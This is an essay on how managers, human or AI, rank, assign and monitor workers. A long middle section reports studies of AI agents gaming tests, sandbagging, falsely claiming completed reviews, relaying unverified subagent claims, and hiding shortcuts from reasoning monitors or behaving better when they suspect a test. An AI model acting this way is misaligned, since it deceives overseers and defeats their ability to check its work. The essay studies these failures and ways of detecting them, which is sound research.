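Even a perfect judge can mislead a manager if the workers have different tasks. Take the forty tickets that Ines closed last month and the twelve that Tom closed, and suppose that these repairs lasted:

| | Easy tickets | Hard tickets | All tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 27 of 30 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Tom | 2 of 2 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

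Tom did better on both kinds of ticket but worse overall because most of his tickets were hard. With so few tickets, even his lead on the hard ones could be luck. A good manager makes the overall comparison more misleading, since she will send the hardest tickets to the best worker. She could assign some tickets at random to get a fair comparison, but then some hard tickets will go to less capable workers.

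Another solution is to estimate difficulty and ability together. Give each worker a strength *s* and each task a difficulty *d*, and assume that the worker succeeds with probability

*s* / (*s* + *d*)

A worker of strength 4 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of difficulty 1 and 50% of the time on tasks of difficulty 4. A computer finds the strengths and difficulties that best fit the results, so success on a task that most workers failed counts for more. This works only if the workers' tasks overlap. If Tom is the only worker assigned payment faults and often fails to fix them, nobody can tell whether the faults are hard or Tom is weak.

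The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula with another worker in place of the task. It suits work such as sales letters, which are easier to compare than to score. Worker *i* beats worker *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ), where *s* is a worker's strength. If Ines's letters beat Tom's 60% of the time, her strength is 1.5 times his. If Tom's beat Ravi's 60% of the time, Ines is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as Ravi, and her letters should beat his about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared their letters. Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two AI models' answers, ranks models with Elo scores, which chess federations developed from the same idea.

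The model assumes that one number describes each worker. That assumption fails if Ines writes better to small shops and Ravi to banks, because the ranking then depends on which customers happened to be in the sample. Pairwise comparison still requires about 780 judgments to tell a worker who wins 55% of the time from one who wins half. If the judge picks the better letter only two-thirds of the time, close to the rate at which OpenAI's judge agreed with experts on office work, the number rises to about 7,000.

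### Who should do which task

Assigning tasks requires a different comparison from ranking workers. Suppose the manager has three jobs to give out today and estimates what each worker's attempt would be worth to the firm, in dollars:

| | Payment fix | Ticket backlog | Customer report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Tom | 80 | 75 | 40 |
| Ravi | 85 | 40 | 35 |

Ines is the best at all three tasks. If the manager gives her the urgent payment fix, the highest possible total is $200, with Tom on the backlog and Ravi on the report. The best arrangement totals $230, with Ines on the report, Tom on the backlog and Ravi on the payment fix. Ines should do the report because she is $30 better at it than the next person, but only $5 better at the payment fix and the backlog. Under the principle economists call comparative advantage, each person should do what they are best at relative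 to the others.

Three workers can be assigned to three tasks in only six ways, while ten workers can be assigned to ten tasks in more than three million. Standard algorithms find the best assignment almost instantly, even for much larger teams, so the difficulty is in estimating the values they use.

Some errors in those values don't affect which assignment looks best. If a biased judge adds $10 to everything Tom does, every possible arrangement looks $10 better, because Tom does exactly one job in each, so the best one stays the best. The same holds for a judge who overrates all customer reports. An error changes the assignment only if it concerns a particular worker at a particular job, and here such errors would have to add up to $25 before another arrangement looked better. So a manager can assign tasks well with scores that would rank the workers wrongly, contrary to the claim that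 good assignment needs a rankable measure. This holds as long as everyone gets one job, but a general bias for or against Tom matters again if the manager is deciding who gets extra work or who can leave the team.

### Trying unproven workers

A manager who always gives tasks to the worker with the best record never learns whether somebody else is better. Worse, a capable worker who fails a few early tasks by bad luck may never get another chance.

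Suppose Ines reliably fixes 80% of payment faults, and a new AI worker is equally likely to fix 90% or 60%. The newcomer's expected success rate is 75%, so Ines should handle the fault if it is the last one. If 100 faults are still to come, the manager does better to give the newcomer ten and keep using it only if it fixes at least nine. On average, the newcomer fixes 0.5 fewer faults during this trial than Ines would. But a 90% worker passes the trial 74% of the time and a 60% worker only 5% of the time, so the manager can expect about 2.4 more successes across the 100 faults than by staying with Ines. The trial is not worthwhile if fewer than 26 faults remain when it starts.

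Trials of AI workers can be less risky than this, because the newcomer can duplicate a task that Ines is doing anyway. If it passes, the firm can run as many copies as it needs, so the result of one trial may apply to thousands of future tasks.

### Preferences that only the worker knows

The dollar table leaves out workers' preferences. Valenzuela-Stookey (2025), in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, models a firm that knows exactly how productive each worker is but not how burdensome each one finds each kind of task. The firm must keep every worker's burden below a limit, or people will burn out and leave. It can't rely on asking them, because workers could get less work by exaggerating how hard they find it. Its best option is to offer a menu of jobs and let workers choose.

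Suppose Ines and Tom can each bear a burden of up to 40. Each ticket adds 1 to Ines's burden and each phone call adds 1.5, while for Tom a ticket adds 2 and a call adds 1. The firm offers a menu of two jobs, 40 tickets or 40 calls. Ines takes the tickets and Tom takes the calls, so the firm gets 80 tasks done without knowing who dislikes what. Now suppose a machine takes over the calls. Tom can bear only 20 tickets, but if the firm offers a 20-ticket job, Ines will take one too, because the calls no longer give them a reason to choose different jobs. The firm then gets 40 tickets from the pair, although they could bear 60.

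The effect of automation on the remaining human work can therefore depend on how much the firm knows about its workers' preferences. If it knows nearly everything, automating one kind of task makes the other cheaper to get done and reduces the surplus that workers generate. If it knows little, automation can make the other kind more expensive and increase that surplus. In Valenzuela-Stookey's model, the firm knows what machines cost and they have no preferences to hide, so a firm staffed only by machines doesn't have this problem, at least "for now".

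The main version of the model has a single employer, fixed wages and only two kinds of task. It also assumes that the firm can already measure productivity. So even an AI manager with perfect scores would lack some of what it needs to assign work to people well.

### Average success and consistency

Two AI workers with the same success rate can need very different management. Suppose each succeeds at 90% of tasks. If one always fails at the same 10%, the manager can learn to send those tasks elsewhere. If the other fails at random, any of its work might be wrong, so the manager has to check all of it or accept some failures.

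In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 AI models answered 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate how often it would get all four variants right four times in a row (16 correct answers in total).

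| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are 6.6 points apart on a single try, but 29.4 points apart when they have to be right every time. The wider gap matters to a firm that pays invoices, but a firm that wants one good slogan from several attempts can ignore it.

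The models would be much less consistent if their errors were random. A model with a 97.8% chance of success on every try would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time, and one with a 91.2% chance only 23% of the time. The models did better than this because their errors cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

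Failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the other three, so clustered errors are of limited use to a manager. A manager could learn that a worker fails at one task without knowing what kind of task to avoid giving it. Switching to another model may not help either. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while there were few errors on the other three.

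Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so ordinary work should produce fewer errors. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the answers. Another model reviewed those marked wrong and found that only 3% might have been right. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try. Nobody tested whether they could answer correctly 16 times in a row, so the results don't show that people are more consistent than the models.

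### One evaluation for many copies

As with audits, one evaluation applies to every copy of an AI model. If checking a task costs $10, a 900-task evaluation costs $9,000 for one person, but 90 cents per copy for a model running as 10,000 copies. An automated firm can therefore know its workers far better than most employers know theirs, provided the copies have the same instructions, tools and settings as the one it tested.

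The evidence goes out of date when the model changes. Claude Fable 5.1 got 49.7% of the groups in *Humanity's First Exam* completely right, while Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%. A firm may not get to choose when its model changes. Shortly before Kelly and colleagues ran their evaluation, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Settings can also change the ranking. At the highest reasoning effort Kelly and colleagues allowed, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the older GPT-6 Astra by 92.4% to 83.4%. At low effort, which costs less, the older model led by 80.9% to 74.3%, though that gap could be due to chance. Changing the type of task can also reverse a ranking. Gemini 4 Hydrogen was more consistent than Claude Fable 5.2 on mathematical and rule-following questions (93.3% against 83.3%) but less consistent on questions about images (47.9% against 62.4%).

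A manager can check whether an old evaluation still holds by giving the old and new versions of a model the same tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds the precaution of first comparing two samples of work from the same model. Any difference between those samples is due to chance, so the new version has to differ from the old one by more than that before the manager concludes that the model has changed. The comparison between versions requires access to the old one, which an AI company may already have withdrawn.

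### Experiments with AI systems that assign work

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* tested AI managers built on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 20 simulated workflows, including an airline launch, a marketing campaign and a university accreditation. The teams consisted of AI workers and simulated people. One manager took actions at random. A second reasoned about each action as the work went on, up to 100 actions. The third assigned every task at the start, based on descriptions of the workers' skills, and did not intervene after that. Each manager ran every workflow five times.

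| Manager | Goals achieved (0 to 1) | Constraints respected (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Step-by-step management | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| All tasks assigned at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Assigning all tasks at the start achieved the most, and continuing to manage the work seems to have hindered it. The step-by-step manager's workflows took 46.9 simulated hours on average, largely because tasks waiting for a simulated person delayed the tasks that depended on them. But that manager kept better to constraints such as deadlines and required approvals, especially in work with many documents and audits. Which manager ranks first therefore depends on how much the owner cares about those constraints.

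The step-by-step manager also completed about 80% of the tasks in its plans but achieved only 31% of the goals, so counting finished tasks would have made it look much better than it was. AI judges scored the deliverables that made up the goals. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could achieve.

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested whether AI teams need anyone to assign the work, in more than 20,000 runs. In one arrangement, a coordinator gave every agent a role and they all worked at once. In another, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each read the finished work of the agents before it, then chose its own role or dropped out. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams that took turns scored 0.875 on complex tasks, 14% higher than the 0.767 scored by teams with a coordinator. The advantage was about 12%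 with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

In a pilot with a weaker model, agents did worst when they all chose their roles at the same time, scoring 0.503, compared with 0.640 under a coordinator and 0.724 when they took turns. Agents choosing simultaneously could not see one another's choices, so they duplicated roles. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with free choice than with fixed roles (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organising themselves, though GLM-5 did benefit when its agents took turns.

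These results are weaker evidence against managers than they appear. Agents that took later turns could build on finished work, while the coordinator's agents worked without seeing one another's results. The gain may come from that information and not from the freedom to choose a role. A coordinator that read each result before assigning the next task might do as well. Taking turns is also slow, because the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen. The tasks were artificial, and AI judges supplied all the quality scores.

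Managers that match tasks to role descriptions can also spread work unevenly. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a year at a software company with 15 agents. Each task went to the agent whose role description fitted it best. With weaker models, a few roles got too much of the work and others had little to do.

*From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to management by track record. It describes OneManCompany, a system in which AI agents fill a company's jobs and a human chief executive approves the hires. A human resources agent shortlists workers from a marketplace based on their skills and community ratings. Supervising agents break projects into tasks, assign them using each worker's profile and past performance, and must accept each result before it moves on. The paper discusses the choice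 between using proven workers and trying new ones, but leaves it to the supervising agent's judgement rather than a formula.

On 50 software projects, OneManCompany scored 84.67% at a cost of about $7 per project. The best system in earlier tests scored 69.19%. An AI judge does part of the grading here too. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025), written by the benchmark's makers, reports that they trained a model for this grading and that it agreed with people more than 90% of the time on programs with a fixed interface.

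It is hard to say how much of the gain came from management, because OneManCompany's workers ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the best earlier result came from Claude 4.5 working alone. A fair test would give the same model the same projects with and without the company structure. Fifty projects is also a small sample. If each project were scored pass or fail, distinguishing 85% from 69% would take about 110 separate projects for each system, or fewer if both systems worked on the same ones.

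OneManCompany also reviews its workers after every three projects. An agent that fails three reviews in a row goes on an improvement plan, with coaching and closer supervision, and the system removes it if it fails another. If a good agent has a 20% chance of failing any one review through bad luck, its chance of failing four in a row is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600, so the rule protects good workers well against random error. It doesn't protect them against a reviewer that consistently marks down an agent's style, because the same mistake would recur at every review. The rule is also slow, since even an agent that fails every review stays for twelve projects. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured what the reviews contribute to the company's results.

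## Slacking by AI workers, and whether AI supervisors catch it

An AI worker may fail its reviews because it can't do the job or because it is delivering less than it could. Its manager needs to know which, because a worker that lacks the ability needs an easier task, but one that is slacking may slack on the easier task too.

AI workers can slack even though they don't get tired or want to go home. Suppose Ravi is an AI system, and his manager asks him to search the payment system's 200 files for security holes. He may stop after 120. He may pass a test without meeting its purpose, for example with a repair that works only for the test customer's card. He may report the search as complete when it isn't. Or he may deliberately do poor work because training has left him with a goal that good work would interfere with. None of this requires a dislike of effort. A worker may learn to stop early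 because the graders in its training gave hasty jobs with confident reports the same marks as thorough ones.

When a firm rents its AI workers, slacking can also have an old-fashioned motive. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent that privately chooses which AI model to use and how much computing to spend on the task. Suppose the firm pays a supplier a share *s* of what the result is worth. A strong model produces a result worth $80 and costs the supplier $14 to run, while a weak one produces a result worth $60 and costs $4. The supplier uses the strong model only if

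80*s* − 14 ≥ 60*s* − 4

The firm therefore has to hand over at least half and keeps $40. It could keep $56 by paying just enough to cover the cost of the weak model, even though the strong model creates $10 more in total. Sreenivas and Larson derive a general version of this threshold, and learning algorithms that played both sides of their game settled close to the predicted contract.

### Telling slacking from inability

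A worker is slacking, deliberately or not, only if it could have done better, and a poor result alone doesn't show that. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. The figure comes from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a model. The model may have been slacking, but it might also have quit because it couldn't work out how to run the experiment.

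A manager can settle some cases by checking logs. If Ravi never opened 80 of the files and nothing prevented him, their difficulty can't explain why he missed what was in them. A manager can also give the same task to several copies of the worker. If some copies open every file, the others could have done so too. On harder tasks, success by some copies is weaker evidence that the others slacked, because a worker can be unreliable without slacking. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, about half of the models' shortfall came from questions that the same model sometimes got right.

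Better evidence comes from changing the conditions while keeping the task equally hard. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. So Fable 5.2 could usually refrain from the shortcut, though this doesn't show that it could have solved the task honestly. A manager who relied on an obvious test would have seen about a fifth as many shortcuts as Fable 5.2 took without the line. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

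Deliberate underperformance is the hardest kind of slacking to identify, because a worker that fails on purpose may leave the same log as one that tries and fails. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that it is a rational response to imperfect monitoring when an AI worker's goal may conflict with its manager's, the worker knows things about its own steps that the manager doesn't, and it knows it is being overseen. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), describes case studies of leading models sabotaging code and mislabelling, which show that it can happen but not how often. In Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reports that its model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

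### Reports of work that nobody did

There is far more evidence on false reports, because they can be checked against logs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service. They also asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once, so memory limits did not prevent a full review.

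The agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a single line was enough for a file to count as read. In four out of five of these incomplete runs, the final report misled the reader. Some reports claimed a full review, and others simply left out the gap. The figures for five of the models were:

| Model | Runs that opened every file | False claim of a full review (incomplete runs) | Gap not mentioned (incomplete runs) |
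|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |

These false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of them, and agents that falsely claimed to have opened them all missed 58%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but anyone reading their reports would know that somebody still had to check the files.

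The rates are probably higher than they would be in most office work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The AI companies have since replaced several of these models.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. OpenAI had already tried to fix this in an earlier model, o3. It blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it trained the model on impossible tasks, rewarding it for honestly admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still wrote misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. An AI manager would repeat the graders' mistake if it kept whichever version of a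 worker submitted the reports that looked most complete.

In ordinary programming work, false reports are less frequent but still common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from a random sample of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of these reports, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 13% contained three or more.

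The study also covered 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn after a user challenged it. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often done some real work. One agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings, but the page still requested only 100. Another passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project. Dealing with such a claim took the user 4.3 further messages on average. The sample includes only claims that users noticed, so subtler kinds may be more common than it suggests.

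Such errors don't prove that an agent was slacking. The agent that raised the search limit may well have believed that the page would change. But an error does the same damage to a manager who relies on reports, whether it was an honest mistake or a convenient one.

Admissions of failure seem to be much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked AI agents' reports on building other agents against records of the work. The records contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. (With only 21 such reports, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as 13%.) In one case, a judge told Qwen3.6 that the citations didn't match, and one round later the model called its web-research agent complete and validated. A manager that can check only some reports should therefore mostly check those that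 claim success. It should also not treat an admission of failure as worse than an unchecked claim of success, or it will soon get fewer admissions.

### How well an AI supervisor catches false reports

An AI manager can read the whole log, which few human managers have time to do. Yang and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a report and the log of the work before it. When they simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, the model caught 60% of them. They then built a detector on the same model, with guidance based on the kinds of false claim they had found. It checked each claim in the report against the log and caught 87%.

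The figures imply that about a fifth of claims were false or unsupported. Out of 100 claims, the detector would catch about 17 of the 20 bad ones and wrongly flag 2 good ones, while the plain request would catch 12 and wrongly flag 3. Both used the same model and records, so the improvement came from the method. In one report, an agent claimed to have built "infinite scroll", where a page keeps loading as the user moves down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. The detector caught the difference, and the plain request missed it.

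This is the best evidence here that AI supervisors can catch slacking, but it covers only slacking that leaves a contradiction in the record. An accurate report can still describe poor work. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents that had read all the lines needed to spot a planted defect still failed to report it 17% of the time. The log shows that an agent read the lines, but not whether it could have understood them with more effort.

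As with audits, catching slacking doesn't deter workers that bear no penalty, so the manager still has to act on what it finds.

### Reading workers' reasoning

Most leading AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems very useful to a manager. If Ravi's reasoning includes a plan to pass the test without fixing the fault, a manager who reads it can stop him before he changes the code.

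Google found that such reasoning can become less informative when training penalizes what it contains. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

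Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a month at the start of training and mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning, and at the end took 126 in a month and mentioned 80. A manager who counted the mentioned shortcuts would see a 10% drop, and one who searched for the telltale words would see a 61% drop. But the shortcuts the model didn't mention would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

The run was small and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

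An AI manager can follow the same rule by using workers' reasoning to choose what to audit and basing its decisions on what it finds in the work. If it instead replaces every worker whose reasoning reveals a shortcut and copies those whose reasoning looks clean, it selects for workers that don't reveal their shortcuts, even if it never trains any of them. Using the reasoning only to choose audits should weaken that pressure but won't remove it, because workers that reveal less will still be audited less.

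Even before the penalty had any effect, the model left one in nine of its shortcuts unmentioned. How useful written reasoning is also depends on the model. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

### Sending work back

A supervisor who suspects slacking can order the worker to redo the job. In a September 2026 experiment at Leiden University, Agachan and colleagues had AI teams write business reports on laptops. The experiment shows what can happen when a manager suspects slacking and orders work redone without being able to verify it.

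Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. The manager could order revisions in the hierarchical team but only comment in the flat one. Agachan and colleagues assigned five leading models to the roles at random, but kept the same assignment for the hierarchical and flat teams' reports on each laptop. The 86 runs formed 43 pairs, and only the manager's authority differed within each pair.

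The judges scored the flat teams higher on usefulness (*d* = 0.42) and clarity (*d* = 0.34), where *d* is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a normal curve, a *d* of 0.42 means the flat team scores higher on usefulness for about two laptops out of three. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) and took 34% longer.

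The drafts show that the harm came from the revisions managers ordered. Managers sent drafts back in 32 of the 43 hierarchical runs. Writers typically kept 88% of the previous draft, softened its claims and added qualifications. No revision was a substantial rewrite. The writers complied even though they faced no penalty for ignoring an order, but their changes hardly touched the analysis. In the 11 runs where the manager never sent anything back, the reports scored slightly higher than the flat team's, though 11 pairs are too few to rule out chance.

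Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps where the manager can verify the work and harms where it can't. They therefore recommend that a manager order revisions when the work fails a check, rather than relying on its impression of quality. This is sensible advice, but their experiment tested only the effect of authority where the manager can't verify the work. Of the 86 reports, 85 stated all the laptops' specifications correctly, so there were almost no verifiable errors for a manager to catch. Support for the claim that authority helps comes from other research they cite, in which a layered team called OrgAgent did better than a flat one on questions with checkable answers.

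The harmful half has weaknesses too. The experiment covered one kind of report, and the AI judges that scored the reports often disagreed. The five judges' agreement was at most 0.30 for usefulness and 0.17 for clarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usefulness result holds whichever judge is left out, but the clarity result loses statistical significance if any one of three of the judges is removed. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 clear choices, which is close to chance. One preferred it in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in only 7 of 19.

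### An AI chief executive and its shopkeeper

The Leiden managers had little slacking to catch, but the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office was plainly doing badly when the company appointed an AI chief executive for the shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment with Andon Labs in which Claudius, a version of Claude, sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff. In the first phase, Claudius had lost money, partly by giving discounts and free items to people who asked for them.

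The new chief executive, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount would have given up only part. An owner who tracked only discounts would have missed these losses and judged Cash a great success.

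The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash. It attributes many of the problems to training that made the models eager to please, and says Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. Neither saw anything wrong with a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

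Procedures helped more than supervision did. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with research tools before quoting them to a customer, and it then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. A second worker, which had the separate job of designing custom merchandise, was also more successful than the chief executive.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, which are well behind today's, and a current model might well refuse more of the refunds. But if the worker and the manager improve together, the manager could still miss whatever the worker misses.

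### Whether copies escape the principal-agent problem

*What fully automated firms will look like* claims that copies of one mind have no principal-agent problem. This is partly right, and Robin Hanson's distinction between agency rents and agency failure helps show which part. A firm that owns its AI workers doesn't have to pay them extra to be careful, and the workers have no salaries to protect from one another, so agency rents mostly disappear. A firm that rents its workers may still pay agency rents to the supplier.

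Agency failure, in which the owner gets less than he wanted, still happens in AI-run companies. Claudius and Cash had almost no conflict, but they agreed with each other and with the customers at the owner's expense. Copies of a model also share its habits, so if a model tends to claim work it hasn't done, a firm made of its copies has that tendency at every level.

Copies of an AI don't automatically know what other copies have done, because each sees its own files and conversations. Patel expects this to stop mattering, since AI systems would exchange their internal representations directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Better communication would help a manager that currently sees only a report. But the agents that falsely claimed full reviews already had the evidence against those claims in their own records, so better communication alone would not have made their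 reports true.

Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. They told some agents to hand substantial parts of the review to subagents (helper agents that report back) and forbade others to delegate. Delegation raised the share of reviews that covered every file. But when the review was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Among the Claude models, delegation made misleading reports more common. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

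Malenfant cites a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which AI models playing the principal preferred enforceable incentive contracts to trust-based arrangements when dealing with AI agents. So AI principals don't seem to assume that AI agents will cooperate, either.

Patel's best reply would be that he has far more capable systems in mind, but the evidence on whether capability helps is mixed. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, the more capable models in each family were no more honest about incomplete reviews than the less capable ones. On tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But in some of those runs, Fable 5.2's description of its solution gave slightly different numbers from its code, which at first led peralice to think the grader had made a mistake.

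None of these experiments isolates the effect of using a copy of the worker as its manager. The Leiden teams mixed models at random, the detector for false reports checked whatever agents developers used, and Project Vend had no comparison shop with another company's model as chief executive. A direct test would give the same logs to a copy of the worker and to an equally capable manager built on a different model, then count the false reports each missed. If the copy missed no more than the other manager, Patel's case would be much stronger.

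## What sensors and monitoring reveal about human workers

Monitoring captures only part of what a human worker does, whereas an AI worker leaves a full log. A manager may know when an employee signed in, which files he opened and how long he spent on the phone. But if the employee has the payment system open for two hours without typing anything, the manager can't tell from these records whether he was working out why it fails under heavy traffic or wasn't working at all.

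Firms can record a lot about such a day, but each kind of record directly shows only something narrow, and the manager has to infer the rest.

| Record | Shows directly | Manager has to infer | Work it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence (badges, logins) | When somebody arrived or signed in | Whether they worked | Work away from the desk |
| Location (satellite tracking, wearables) | Where a person or vehicle is | Why it stopped there | Anything people do in one place |
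| Machine data (engines, tills, scanners) | What the machine did, and when | Whether the worker or something else caused it | Courtesy, care, tasks without a machine |
| Keystrokes and screens | Typing, clicks, open programs | Whether the typing was any use | Reading, thinking, talking |
| Calls | Length, words, tone | Whether the customer's problem is solved | Follow-up after the call |
| Video | Movement within view | Purpose and effort | Mental work, anything off camera |
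| Messages and documents | Who wrote what to whom | Whose idea it was | Help that people give in person |

Monitoring software can present an inference as if it were a record. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) mentions systems that work out how long employees spend in meetings and which employees influence others. Meeting time is mostly available from a calendar, but influence is an inference about who listens to whom, and it may miss a colleague whom everybody consults in person.

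A manager has to infer the least when a job is mostly operating a machine. Some of the best field evidence on monitoring comes from such jobs.

### What tracking did for truck dispatchers

In the late 1980s, American trucking firms began installing two kinds of on-board computer. A trip recorder stores when the truck was running, how fast it went and when it braked hard, and the firm reads the data after the driver returns. An electronic vehicle management system records the same data, transmits the truck's position almost live, and lets the driver exchange messages with the dispatcher, who assigns trucks to loads. Before these systems, drivers out of radio range typically stopped every three or four hours to phone in.

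Trip recorders and more advanced onboard computers can both reveal speeding and unauthorised breaks, but only the advanced system helps the dispatcher while the truck is on the road. Comparing them helps separate two possible benefits of monitoring: better-behaved drivers and better-informed dispatchers. Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, made this comparison with US Census surveys of truck owners, including 23,183 trucks in 1997. He measured how many miles a truck drove with cargo during each period it was in use. Trucks with the advanced system drove 13% more loaded miles than trucks with no computer. For trip recorders, the difference was about 2%.

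A raw comparison of annual mileage would have been misleading, because a dispatcher with spare trucks may send out the best-equipped ones first. They would then cover more miles in a year even if the computer did nothing. The survey asked how many weeks each truck worked but not how many shifts. Let *g* be the percentage gain in loaded miles per shift and *s* the percentage difference in shifts. For small differences, roughly,

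difference in annual loaded miles = *g* + *s*

difference in weeks worked = θ*s*

θ is the percentage rise in weeks worked for each 1% rise in shifts. Hubbard estimated it by comparing trucks of different ages. Firms use old trucks less often, but he assumed that an old truck can do about as much work per shift as a new one. If so, annual miles fall with age only because old trucks work fewer shifts, and comparing that fall with the fall in weeks gives θ. Suppose trucks with computers cover 23% more loaded miles and work 5% more weeks, and θ is 0.5. They then work 10% more shifts, which accounts for 10 of the 23 percentage points, and better use of each shift accounts for the other 13.

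Better-run firms may have bought more computers, and the survey can't rule this out because it doesn't identify the trucks' owners. But about three-quarters of the benefit was on long hauls in general-purpose trailers. Dispatchers gain most from knowing where a truck is on those trips, because the truck may need a return load far from home. A firm that was simply better run should have done better on other trips too. Hubbard estimates that the improved dispatching raised capacity use across the industry by 3.3%, worth about $16 billion a year.

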